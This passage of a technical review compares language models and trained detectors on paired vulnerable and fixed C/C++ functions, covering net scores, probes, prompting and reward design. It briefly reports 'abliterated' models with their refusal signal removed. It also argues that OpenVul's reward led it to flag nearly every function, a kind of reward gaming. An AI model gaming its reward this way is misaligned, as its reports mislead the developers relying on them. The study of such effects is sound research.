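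The other 61 were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. The researchers ran these themselves, and only on the 1,000 pooled pairs.

Each model judged every function three times, with some randomness in sampling, and the majority verdict counted. Each answer could use up to 32,768 tokens, including any reasoning before the verdict.

### Results on PrimeVul

The table gives the seven API models' results on 200 PrimeVul pairs, in percent, with net scores in points. The last column is the share of all functions that each model flagged, calculated from the F1 and net score. The published figures are rounded, so some net scores differ by a point from the value the two columns before them give.

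| Model | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score | F1 | Flag rate (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 18 | 4 | 14 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 4 | 14 | 63 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 66 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 11 | 6 | 53 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 60 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 | 1 | 5 | 43 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 10 | −3 | 53 | 60 |

Standard errors on these net scores are about 2 to 4 points. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 score clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-Coder score just above the range that chance would explain, while Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 score within it.

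GPT-4 had a net score of 4.6 on PrimeVul's pairs in 2024, and Opus 4.8 did no better two years later. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 9 points higher than GPT-4, a gain of roughly 2.5 standard errors. Their scores are also within noise of the 16 scored by ReVD, the trained detector. But DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and no 2026 model in the panel beat it on these pairs.

On pair-correct alone, Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, would rank almost level with Grok 4.3 and well ahead of Opus 4.8. Its net score is much weaker because it got 11% of pairs backwards.

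Rankings also changed from one collection to the next. On PairVul, which consists of Linux kernel fixes, Opus 4.8 had a net score of 15 points and Grok 4.3 had 11. Averaged over all six collections, the two tie for first at 11.4 points, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (9.3), Qwen3-8B (9.0) and GPT-5.2 (5.6). That average gives the 33 SecLLMHolmes pairs as much weight as the 1,000 pooled ones. Without the SecLLMHolmes pairs, Grok 4.3 leads with about 14 points to Opus 4.8's 11.

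Few of these rankings are reliable. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared adjacent models in each collection's pair-correct ranking, and only three of the 36 differences could be distinguished from noise.

### F1 follows the flag rate

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 on PrimeVul but one of the lower pair-correct rates. The same mismatch appeared across the whole study. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured how closely F1 tracked other scores across 42 combinations of seven models and six collections. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to +1.

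F1 had a correlation of +0.86 with the both-flagged rate and +0.16 with pair-correct. The uncertainty interval for the second correlation ran from −0.16 to +0.46, so F1 and pair-correct may be unrelated.

The pooled set has enough pairs to show this in detail. The table adds Qwen3.6-27B, one of the best open models, to the seven API models. All figures are percentages except the net scores.

| Model | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Net score | F1 |
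|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7 | 51.8 | 19.2 | 4.2 | 20.5 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 12.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
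| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 60.8 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 here, 67.2, but a program that labels every function vulnerable would score 66.7. Grok 4.3 has almost the same F1 but more than twice the net score, so F1 barely distinguishes the two models.

### How many models beat a detector with no skill?

On the pooled set, 37 of the 68 models had net scores too close to zero to distinguish from a detector that flags functions at a fixed rate. Thirty scored clearly above zero, by 3 to 22 points, and one scored clearly below. The 37 may still have a little skill, because even 1,000 pairs leave a margin of error of a few points.

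Of the 68 models, 64 also gave both versions of a pair the same verdict more often than chance would produce. Opus 4.8, for example, flagged 63% of the pooled functions. A fixed-rate detector flagging that share without reading the code would give matching verdicts on 53% of pairs, but Opus 4.8 did so on 80%. Cichoń and Dmitruk concluded from these results that the text shared by the two versions determines the verdict.

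This is true of most pairs but overstated for the better models. When Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right on 177 pairs and backwards on 19. Grok 4.3 was right on 254 and backwards on 37. In 2024, GPT-4 was right on 73 and backwards on 47, on PrimeVul alone. The newer models still overlook most fixes, but when a fix changes their verdict, the change is usually correct.

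### Small models and reasoning

The best open models matched the best API model. Qwen3.6-27B scored 20.5 points and an "abliterated" copy of it scored 21.9, against 21.7 for Grok 4.3. Abliteration removes the internal signal that makes a model refuse requests. It made little difference to the net score in seven of the eight models tested with and without it, so reluctance to discuss security flaws probably isn't what limits these models' scores.

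Model size still seems to matter within a family. Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored 3.3 points with 1.7 billion parameters, 9.6 with 4 billion, 12.2 with 8 billion and 14.1 with 14 billion. The differences between adjacent sizes are small, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.5 through the API, but the overall rise is too large to be noise. A 30-billion-parameter version scored 10.6, though it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

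Reasoning separates the open models more sharply. Of the 22 that wrote out a complete block of reasoning in at least half of their answers, 13 had net scores above 5 points, compared with only two of the other 39. One of those two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also reasons but returns its reasoning separately. But 11 of the 15 models above 5 points are versions of Qwen, so something else in Qwen's training could explain part of the pattern.

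The prompt also favoured reasoning models. It asked for the verdict on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand had to answer before writing any analysis. In Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool* (2026), every model could work through the function before giving a verdict, and reasoning looked much less useful. The study used 187 PrimeVul pairs with functions of at most 150 lines. A DeepSeek model without built-in reasoning flagged 36% of the functions and found 45% of the vulnerable ones. A DeepSeek model with reasoning flagged 69% and found 78%, but cleared only 36% of the repaired versions. Both had a balanced accuracy somewhat below 60%. Liu and Gao concluded that reasoning had made the model more likely to flag functions, but no better at distinguishing vulnerable versions from repaired ones.

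### Security-tuned models

The seven open models with extra training for security work scored between −3 and +4 points, with three below zero. VulnLLM-R, the 7B model that beat o3 on its developers' own benchmark, scored 3.8. OpenVul, a 4B model trained by reinforcement learning to detect vulnerabilities, scored 3.2 and flagged 96% of functions as vulnerable. Qwen3-4B, the general model that OpenVul's name refers to, scored 9.6.

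The protocol put VulnLLM-R at a disadvantage. In 27% of its answers, the model gave its verdict in the format it had learned in training instead of the required line, so the scoring program couldn't read it. When language models read those answers instead, VulnLLM-R's pair-correct rate rose from 7% to 12%. But its net score is still just 4.6 when calculated only from pairs with two readable verdicts. VulnLLM-R also ran without its developers' extra stage, which lists possible flaw types.

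Even allowing for that, the result weakens the case that training a small model to reason about security makes it better at detecting vulnerabilities than general models. VulnLLM-R's high scores came from an easier benchmark. On real functions and their patched versions, it scored lower than several general models of similar size.

The study tested no conventional trained detectors, such as ReVD or a fine-tuned CodeBERT, so it can't show how general models compare with them. In *PatchCon*, Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026) report that a CodeBERT detector trained on Linux kernel pairs from the PairVul collection got 33% of its test pairs right, compared with 6% to 19% for the seven API models on a different sample of PairVul.

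### Reading verdicts and raising the output limit

Some of the earlier conflicts between studies could have come from differences in how researchers extracted a verdict from a model's answer. To test this, Cichoń and Dmitruk had three open language models judge whether each answer on the pooled set concluded that the function was vulnerable. The median change in pair-correct was 0.1 points.

A few models' scores changed far more than that. An abliterated version of gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" on the first line for nearly every function, regardless of its analysis. Its pair-correct rate was 0.6% when scored by the first line and 16% to 18% when scored by the judges.

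Scores also depended on which model acted as judge. With gpt-oss-120b as judge, GPT-5.2 fell from 11.1% to 6.4%, and the Qwen3.6 models lost between 6 and 11 points. This judge often recorded a flaw when the analysis had found none, usually when the function was the repaired version. The Qwen3.6 models lost at most 3 points with the other two judges. In a smaller test with Grok 4.3 as a judge, it returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty answers it received.

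Output limits may also have affected scores, since PrimeVul's original configuration stopped chain-of-thought answers at 1,024 tokens. At that limit, 19% of GPT-5.2's answers ended without a verdict. At 4,096 tokens, under 1% did, though DeepSeek-R1 still failed to finish 11% of its answers.

Raising GPT-5.2's token limit from 1,024 to 32,768 increased its pair-correct rate on 90 pairs from 6.7% to 8.9%. The uncertainty interval for that gain runs from −2.2 to +6.7 points, so the test rules out a large gain in points but not a doubling of GPT-5.2's score.

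### The prompt was never varied

Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single prompt throughout and list this among the study's limits. It may be the most important one.

In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) tested an earlier Claude model for the security company ZeroPath, using all 435 PrimeVul pairs. He asked the model to list any flaws in each function and counted the function as flagged if the list wasn't empty. One prompt asked only for the list, and two others also required evidence for each flaw. In a fourth set-up, a second agent reviewed the findings, and the model then had to revise or drop them. The rates below are percentages, each the median of three runs. The net scores are approximate because they are calculated from the two median flag rates.

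| Set-up | Vulnerable flagged | Fixed flagged | Pair-correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of flaws | 63.4 | 52.4 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| Brief evidence | 52.2 | 36.6 | 19.3 | 15.6 |
| Detailed justification | 54.6 | 37.7 | 20.1 | 16.9 |
| Detailed justification and reviewing agent | 57.2 | 43.2 | 23.2 | 14.0 |

Requiring evidence raised the net score by about 5 points, mainly by reducing false alarms on repaired functions. Adding the reviewing agent gave the best pair-correct rate, but the net score was slightly lower than with the detailed prompt alone because the share of reversed pairs rose from about 3% to 9%. Results with the agent were also the least stable, which Walker gives as a reason not to call that set-up the best. With the agent, 175 pairs were correct in at least one run but only 49 in all three, compared with 117 and 64 without it.

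Opus 4.6 with the detailed prompt scored about 12 points higher than the newer Opus 4.8 did under Cichoń and Dmitruk's protocol. The gap is unlikely to be noise, and the prompt is a more plausible cause than the newer model being worse. Opus 4.6's net score of 16.9 is close to ReVD's 16.1 on the same number of PrimeVul pairs. By this measure, a general model without task training, when asked to justify its findings, had matched that trained detector by April 2026.

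Other changes to a prompt only alter how readily a model flags code as vulnerable. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) kept the code fixed and varied the rest of the prompt for eight models. They attributed a function to a principal security engineer or a junior developer, reworded the task, or said that an earlier scan had found the code safe or vulnerable. All eight models' verdicts shifted, and rewording the task had the largest average effect. Correct detections and false alarms changed by nearly the same amount, while precision stayed almost flat.

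With a different prompt, the models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study could therefore have ranked differently on F1 without any difference in skill. Requiring evidence before the verdict might also have raised the net scores, especially for the models that don't reason first.

The panel's scores also cover only C and C++ pairs, so they don't show how the models would do on Java or Python. The study has no human scores on the same pairs, which makes it hard to know how much room there is for improvement. Four of the five public collections and the source of many of the pooled pairs are older than every model tested, so the models may have seen both the flaws and their fixes during training. That would normally raise scores, so it can't explain why they are so low.

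### What a probe can find inside the models

A model may give the same verdict to both versions because it doesn't detect the fix, or because it detects the fix but doesn't reflect it in the verdict. To distinguish these cases, Cichoń and Dmitruk examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations over each function and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate vulnerable functions from fixed ones. They tested the probe only on projects it hadn't been trained on.

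A pair counted as correct if the probe scored the vulnerable version higher than the other. For six open models, the probes ranked 81% or 82% of pairs correctly. The models' own verdicts ranked 50% to 57% correctly, counting ties as half right. Asking the models for a plain yes or no and comparing the probabilities of the two answers did no better than chance.

Code length explains some of that gap. Fixes usually add code, and the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that always calls the shorter version vulnerable would score higher than every probe.

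A fairer test uses the 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe still ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, while a classifier that used only the words and symbols in the code ranked 64% correctly. So the activations contain information about the fix beyond its length and vocabulary.

The probes seem to detect added code. In the 125 pairs where the fix made the function shorter, the median probe got 55% right, close to chance. A probe could rank the repaired version of `save_label` as safer because it has an extra `if` statement of the kind that fixes often add, without determining whether `len` can ever exceed 64.

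The ranking task is also easier than detection. A scanner has to flag or pass a single version of a function based on whether its score is high enough, whereas the probe only had to rank two versions. Cichoń and Dmitruk don't report how well the probe would do on single functions. They also didn't alter the activations to see whether the verdict would change, so it isn't clear whether the models use this information.

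### What the flag rates would mean in a real code base

Opus 4.8 flagged 71% of the vulnerable functions in the pooled set and 55% of the fixed ones. Half of the functions in that set were vulnerable, compared with 2.7% (695 of 25,911) in PrimeVul's full test set.

At the same flag rates, Opus 4.8 would catch about 493 of the 695 vulnerable functions and also flag about 13,900 of the 25,216 safe ones. Only 3.4% of the functions it flagged would be vulnerable, compared with 2.7% of functions picked at random.

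The real figure is probably better, because ordinary safe functions may look less suspicious than just-fixed code. Ding and colleagues' CodeBERT detector flagged 12% of fixed functions but less than 1% of the safe functions in the full test set. Prompted models may show a smaller difference. In Gao and colleagues' test on single functions, where most of the safe ones were ordinary code, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 82% of vulnerable functions and 44% of safe ones. At those rates, about 5% of its alarms on the full test set would be correct.

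Opus 4.8's precision depends heavily on how often it flags ordinary safe functions, which a test on pairs can't measure. If it flagged only 10% of them, its precision would rise to about 16%. Some pipelines already do at least that well. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) cites one, VulnAgent-R2, with an F1 of 39% on PrimeVul's full test set. A detector can reach that score only if it flags fewer than a tenth of the safe functions.

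### Opus 5.5 and other models from late 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 appear to have no published pair results as of early December 2026. The newest scores on PrimeVul's pairs come from SBVUL, a pipeline that Pinzger and colleagues tested with four recent models between August and October.

SBVUL works in two phases, and the model can search the rest of the program in both. A first agent lists statements in the function that an attacker might exploit. For `save_label`, it would list the `memcpy` line. A second agent then traces where the values in each statement come from and what checks they pass, and marks the statement as confirmed, ruled out or uncertain. The function counts as vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one statement.

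The researchers used 200 PrimeVul pairs, with at most 10 from any project. The pair outcomes below are percentages, and the net scores are calculated from them. "Medium" and "extra high" are settings for how much the model reasons.

| Model in SBVUL | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 42.0 | 51.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 39.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 39.0 | 49.5 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 36.5 |
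| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 29.5 | 54.0 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 26.0 | 32.5 | 37.0 | 4.5 | 21.5 |
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 23.5 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 5.0 | 18.5 |

Opus 5.5's net score of 39.5 is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Only Phoenix, whose rules came from the fixes, scored higher on these pairs. ReVD scored 16, and AEGIS, which also had access to the rest of the program, scored 13.6.

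In 73 of the 84 pairs that Opus 5.5 got right at the higher setting, it had confirmed a statement that the researchers had independently marked as exploitable, and a judge accepted its explanation, so most of the correct pairs weren't lucky guesses.

How much of the gain comes from the model is less clear, because Pinzger and colleagues didn't run Opus 5.5 on the functions alone, and a good pipeline can greatly raise an older model's score. They cite VulTriage, which describes a function's structure and data flow in words and adds general patterns of known flaws. With GPT-4o, VulTriage got 33.8% of pairs right, and the published figures imply a net score of about 27 points, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4o by itself.

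Within SBVUL, though, the choice of model mattered. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 searched or read files only about 7 times per function, compared with nearly 60 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and still scored 13.5 points higher. Much of its advantage must therefore come from how it uses the code it has seen. Raising Opus 5.5's reasoning effort added only six correct pairs and made the second phase cost 3.5 times as much.

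About two thirds of the flaws became public in 2021 or 2022, before developers trained any of these models. Pinzger and colleagues see the many alarms on repaired functions as a sign that the models weren't simply recalling the fixes. That argument is weak because a model that remembered only that a function had once been vulnerable would flag both versions. That kind of memory would raise the both-flagged rate without changing the net score, so it couldn't explain Opus 5.5's lead, though remembering the fixes themselves could.

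False alarms remain the main weakness. At the higher setting, Opus 5.5 flagged 93.5% of the vulnerable functions and 54% of the repaired ones, almost the same false-alarm rate as Opus 4.8 had on the pooled set. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if 3% of a project's functions were vulnerable and Opus 5.5 flagged safe functions at that rate, about 5% of its alarms would be correct, so a developer would have to check about 20 flagged functions for each real flaw.

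## How trained detectors have improved over the same years

CodeBERT, a common baseline for trained detectors, dates from 2020, so a general model that beats it may still score below newer detectors. On PrimeVul's 435 pairs, balanced accuracy rose from 51% for CodeBERT to 58% for ReVD in 2025 and 60% for Reva in 2026. Most of the newer detectors learn from explanations of what makes a function vulnerable as well as from labels.

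### Learning from written reasoning

*VulnLLM-R*, the 7B model that beat o3 on its developers' benchmark, was trained on reasoning written by two larger models. Its developers first discarded the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, a method called rejection sampling. In the main alternative, rationalisation, developers give the teacher model both the code and the answer (for example, the public description of the flaw and the fix), and the teacher writes an explanation that leads to that answer. This produces an explanation for nearly every function, including those the teacher couldn't have solved.

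Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, compared two training methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that already reasons before answering. The version trained by rejection sampling got three times as many pairs right as the version trained on explanations that used information missing from the code. The second version imitated those explanations by making up such information, citing catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities and naming types of flaw that the function didn't contain.

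### Preference training

A model trained only on good explanations doesn't learn to reject bad ones, so preference training uses both. For *R2Vul*, Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a 32B model to explain why each function was vulnerable or safe. They then gave it the opposite label and asked again to get a plausible but wrong explanation. For the vulnerable `save_label`, the wrong explanation might be that the buffer's fixed size makes the copy safe.

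The student learns to write the valid explanation and to make the flawed one less likely. If *P* is the probability it gives an explanation, the odds are *P*/(1 − *P*). Let *r* be the odds of the valid explanation divided by the odds of the flawed one. The training adds a penalty of

−log(*r* / (1 + *r*)),

which is 0.69 when the student finds both equally likely and 0.22 when the valid one has four times the odds.

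The table gives F1 in percent on balanced test sets in five languages. The fourth column shows the same 1.5B model trained only on labels, and the last shows the 32B teacher with the best of four prompts.

| Language | CodeBERT | R2Vul, 1.5B | Same model, labels only | Teacher, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 76.0 | 88.9 | 73.9 | 74.1 |
| JavaScript | 71.4 | 74.1 | 61.5 | 66.9 |
| Java | 75.6 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
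| Python | 64.5 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| C | 70.0 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 66.7 |

R2Vul leads in every language, but part of its lead comes from flagging more functions as vulnerable. On C, balanced accuracy calculated from precision and recall is about 74% for R2Vul, 72% for CodeBERT and 74% for the model trained on labels alone. On Java and Python, R2Vul's balanced accuracy is 7 to 10 points above CodeBERT's, so flagging more functions does not fully explain its lead there. In a revision that August, Weyssow and colleagues reported that the 1.5B model also beat Claude Opus 4.

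These tests are easier than PrimeVul's pairs because they include safe functions unrelated to the vulnerable ones. R2Vul also loses much of its F1 when vulnerable functions are rarer, falling to 39% with ten safe Java functions for each vulnerable one. The version trained on labels alone scored 33% on the same mix.

ReVD also uses preference training. According to Zhu and colleagues, its builders started from Qwen2.5-Coder and generated 28,000 examples of vulnerability reasoning.

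### How OpenVul rewards an answer

R2Vul and ReVD learn from a fixed collection of good and bad explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and receives a score for each, so it gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes. Li and colleagues used this method to build OpenVul from Qwen3-4B.

The data come from PrimeVul and SecVulEval, another collection of security fixes, and the newest tenth (985 pairs) is the test set. Each function comes with its context, including type definitions, global variables and the functions it calls. For `save_label`, the context would include the code of `store_label` but not the callers that set `len`.

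OpenVul first learned from DeepSeek-R1's correct reasoning, then began reinforcement learning. For each function, the model writes a group of answers, and a judge scores them. Training favours answers that score above the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers score +1 and the other six score −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that function.

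Li and colleagues tried four ways of setting the reward:

- **Verdict:** +1 for a correct answer of vulnerable or safe, −1 otherwise. The model ended up worse than before reinforcement learning, probably because it earned rewards for lucky guesses.
- **Type of flaw:** +1 only if the model named the right type or a closely related one. The model began calling nearly everything safe, as VulnLLM-R had in a similar experiment.
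- **Cause:** a second language model compared the explanation with the flaw's public description and the fix. This worked much better.
- **Specification:** a language model wrote a marking guide for each function in advance, covering the type of flaw, its location and the explanation. This worked best, and Li and colleagues used it for OpenVul.

The specification reward is

*R* = 0.4 × type + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × explanation.

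The type scores +1 or −1, and the other two score 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer on `save_label` might correctly name an out-of-bounds write and point to the `memcpy` line, but describe the overflow without mentioning the missing check against the buffer's size. If the judge gave the explanation 0.5, the reward would be 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8.

*VULPO* (2025), which also trains a detector by reinforcement learning, found a similar benefit from rewarding the causal explanation.

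Too much training on the teacher's examples made later reinforcement learning less effective. After reinforcement learning, a model that had gone through the examples five times got 9% fewer pairs correct than one that had gone through them three times, because it tried fewer different lines of reasoning. In one Linux driver, a function used a string without checking that its memory allocation had succeeded, a flaw that the three-pass model found but the five-pass model missed.

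### OpenVul against larger general models

Li and colleagues also scored the models' answers by their explanations, much as Zhu and colleagues did for VulInstruct. Flagging a vulnerable function counts only if the model identifies the real cause. If the model reports a different flaw in the fixed version, the answer counts as correct, because nobody knows whether the function has other flaws.

The columns for named flaws show how often each model reported the target flaw in the vulnerable and fixed versions. These columns and the net scores are derived from the published pair outcomes. All figures except the net scores are percentages.

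| Model | Pair-correct | Named in vulnerable | Named in fixed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 7.5 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning only | 15.0 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, with preference training | 16.9 | 19.8 | 7.0 | 12.8 |
| OpenVul (4B) | 21.1 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| VulnLLM-R (7B) | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 16.0 | 18.2 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
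| Qwen3-235B | 16.3 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.7 | 23.0 | 5.2 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 21.6 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 5.5 | 20.6 |

Training nearly tripled the 4B model's pair-correct rate and brought it level with its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Most of the gain in net score came from the first stage, supervised training to imitate correct reasoning. Li and colleagues spent about 16 GPU-hours on supervised and preference training combined, and about 384 on reinforcement learning.

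OpenVul and DeepSeek-V3.1 identified the same share of real flaws, but OpenVul reported the flaw in the fixed version almost twice as often. DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore leads by only 1.4 points on pair-correct, which could be noise, but by 4.6 points on net score, about two standard errors. No training method in the study beat the best untuned general model, and all the general models in the study date from 2025.

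The scores also depend on whether explanations are judged. Li and colleagues checked 400 answers that untuned Qwen3-4B gave on vulnerable functions. The model had flagged 138 of the functions as vulnerable, but their percentages imply that it gave the right cause for only about 15.

OpenVul's pair-correct rate barely changed, from 21.1% to 20.9%, when a different language model judged its test answers. The original judge had also judged its answers in training, so OpenVul could have learned to write answers that this model would rate highly, but that doesn't seem to explain its score.

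### Why OpenVul did badly on plain verdicts

In Cichoń and Dmitruk's 68-model study, OpenVul flagged nearly every function and had a lower net score than untuned Qwen3-4B. That seems to contradict the table above, where training raised the score by 12 points.

The difference probably comes from how Li and colleagues treat flags on repaired functions. If the reward followed the same rule as the test, OpenVul lost no reward for reporting an unrelated flaw in a repaired function. On a vulnerable function, it could earn a positive reward only by reporting a flaw. The safest policy would then be to report a flaw in nearly every function. A program that counts only the verdicts can't tell the right reports from the wrong ones, though a judge who reads the explanations still can.

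Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested OpenVul on functions without the surrounding context it had seen in training, which may have lowered its score further. Either way, someone using OpenVul to scan a program would have to read a report on almost every function.

Li and colleagues got even worse results with R2Vul and ReVD than with VulnLLM-R. They applied both training recipes to Qwen3-4B, and both versions scored below the untuned model. The ReVD version got 4.6% of pairs right and reversed 14.8%, for a net score of −10. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to rationalisation, which both recipes use.

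A score so far below zero means that the model named the flaw more often after the fix than before it, whereas invented facts could explain a score near zero. The fix itself may hint at the flaw. For example, the repaired `save_label` contains a bounds check, which the model may associate with an overflow. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their result is also for a new model trained with ReVD's recipe on different data, so it doesn't show how the original ReVD would have done.

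### Reva reads the model's activations

Reva detects vulnerabilities without generating a written answer. It works like the linear probes in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, except that it classifies each function separately instead of ranking the two versions of a pair.

*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) gives an open language model a function along with a description of the program's likely attackers, warnings from a conventional code scanner and related code from the same project. The model processes this input once, without generating text. A classifier with 0.57 million parameters then computes a risk score from the activations for the function's tokens at four of the model's layers. Only the classifier is trained on PrimeVul's training functions, partly to score each vulnerable function above its fixed version.

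Lbath and Amini compared Reva with two pipelines running on the same models, VulTriage and VulAgent, on the 435 test pairs. VulAgent uses several agents to propose and check possible flaws. Accuracy and pair outcomes are percentages.

| Model and system | Accuracy | P-C | P-R | Seconds per function | Dollars per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, Reva | 60.0 | 22.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
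| GLM-5.3-Flash, VulTriage | 59.2 | 26.0 | 7.6 | 362 | 13.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, VulAgent | 52.8 | 14.3 | 8.7 | 3,495 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Reva | 59.5 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, VulTriage | 53.9 | 16.1 | 8.3 | 564 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, VulAgent | 54.5 | 20.2 | 11.3 | 5,614 | 306.9 |

Reva is clearly more accurate than both pipelines on Qwen3.8-27B and as accurate as VulTriage on GLM-5.3-Flash. When Lbath and Amini asked the same models for a yes-or-no answer to the same prompt, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than Reva's. The pipelines lose some accuracy because functions for which they returned no verdict count as safe.

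The cost comparison slightly favours Reva. The dollar figures are the time per function multiplied by the rent of one GPU, so they leave out the cost of the agents that describe each project beforehand. That cost arises once per project and would be small if spread over thousands of functions. A user also needs access to a model's activations, which rules out models available only through an API.

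Reva's net score with GLM-5.3-Flash is 20 points, 4 more than ReVD's, a gap small enough to be noise. SBVUL with Claude Opus 5.5 scored about twice as high, at 39.5, on a sample of 200 PrimeVul pairs. With Qwen3.8-27B, SBVUL scored 18.5 and Reva 19.1, so SBVUL's advantage comes mainly from Opus 5.5, which Reva can't use.

VulTriage's original result with GPT-4o was a net score of 27 points. Lbath and Amini ran the released code and couldn't reproduce that score, so it now looks less reliable.

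### A small test of local and commercial models

Some organisations can't send their code to an outside company, so their only option is a small model they can train themselves. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Müller-Uri and Pykälistö, 2026) is a Lund University master's thesis carried out with the Swedish security company Advenica. Müller-Uri and Pykälistö fine-tuned five small open models on memory flaws from PrimeVul and compared them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no extra training.

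CodeLlama 7B had the highest F1 of all the local and commercial models, at only 0.12. In 2024, the StarCoder2 detector had an F1 of 0.18 on PrimeVul's full test set, so the newer models show no progress, although the two test sets differ.

The prompts may have lowered the commercial models' scores, since they included either no examples or two and called for a verdict without step-by-step analysis. Fine-tuning improved the local models' F1, partly by teaching them the required answer format. Müller-Uri and Pykälistö take the result as a sign that their methods were not the best available.

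### Do trained detectors learn the flaw or the kind of code?

Critics of fine-tuning argue that it mostly teaches a model which kinds of code tend to be vulnerable, such as functions that copy network data into a buffer, rather than how to tell whether a particular copy is safe.

To test the idea, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, built TrapEval from two datasets that share about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions. In one, the safe functions are unrelated ordinary code. In the other, they are the fixed versions of the vulnerable functions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on both. These are the results for Qwen3-8B trained on labels alone, in percent:

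| Safe functions in training | Safe functions in test | Vulnerable flagged | Safe flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84.4 | 22.8 | 80.8 |
| Unrelated | Fixed versions | 97.5 | 94.4 | 51.5 |
| Fixed versions | Fixed versions | 72.4 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
| Fixed versions | Unrelated | 77.1 | 74.9 | 51.1 |

A detector that looked excellent on unrelated code wrongly flagged 94% of the fixed functions as vulnerable. The other four models had false-alarm rates of 94% to 95%.

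That figure may overstate the problem, though. The same model flagged 84% of vulnerable functions in one test and 97% in the other, so the two tests can't contain the same vulnerable functions, though both draw on the same pool. Huang and colleagues kept functions from the same commit together within each dataset, but they don't report using the same split for both. If they split the datasets separately, about nine in ten of the vulnerable functions in the second test were in the first dataset's training portion. The model could have memorised these functions, and would then have wrongly flagged their nearly identical fixed versions.

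The first and third rows don't have this problem, and they still differ by 26 points. Results for Qwen3-8B before and after training on written reasoning show a similar pattern. The gap between its detection and false-alarm rates grew from 7 points to 34 on unrelated code, but only from 3 to 6 on fixed versions. Most of what the model learned helped it tell risky code from ordinary code.

Harmless edits also lowered the scores of the detectors trained on labels alone. Their F1 fell by 4 to 7 points when Huang and colleagues renamed parameters, added comments or inserted code that could never run. For models trained on written reasoning, F1 fell by about 1 point at most, but those models missed more flaws even before the edits.

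### What the trainers can answer

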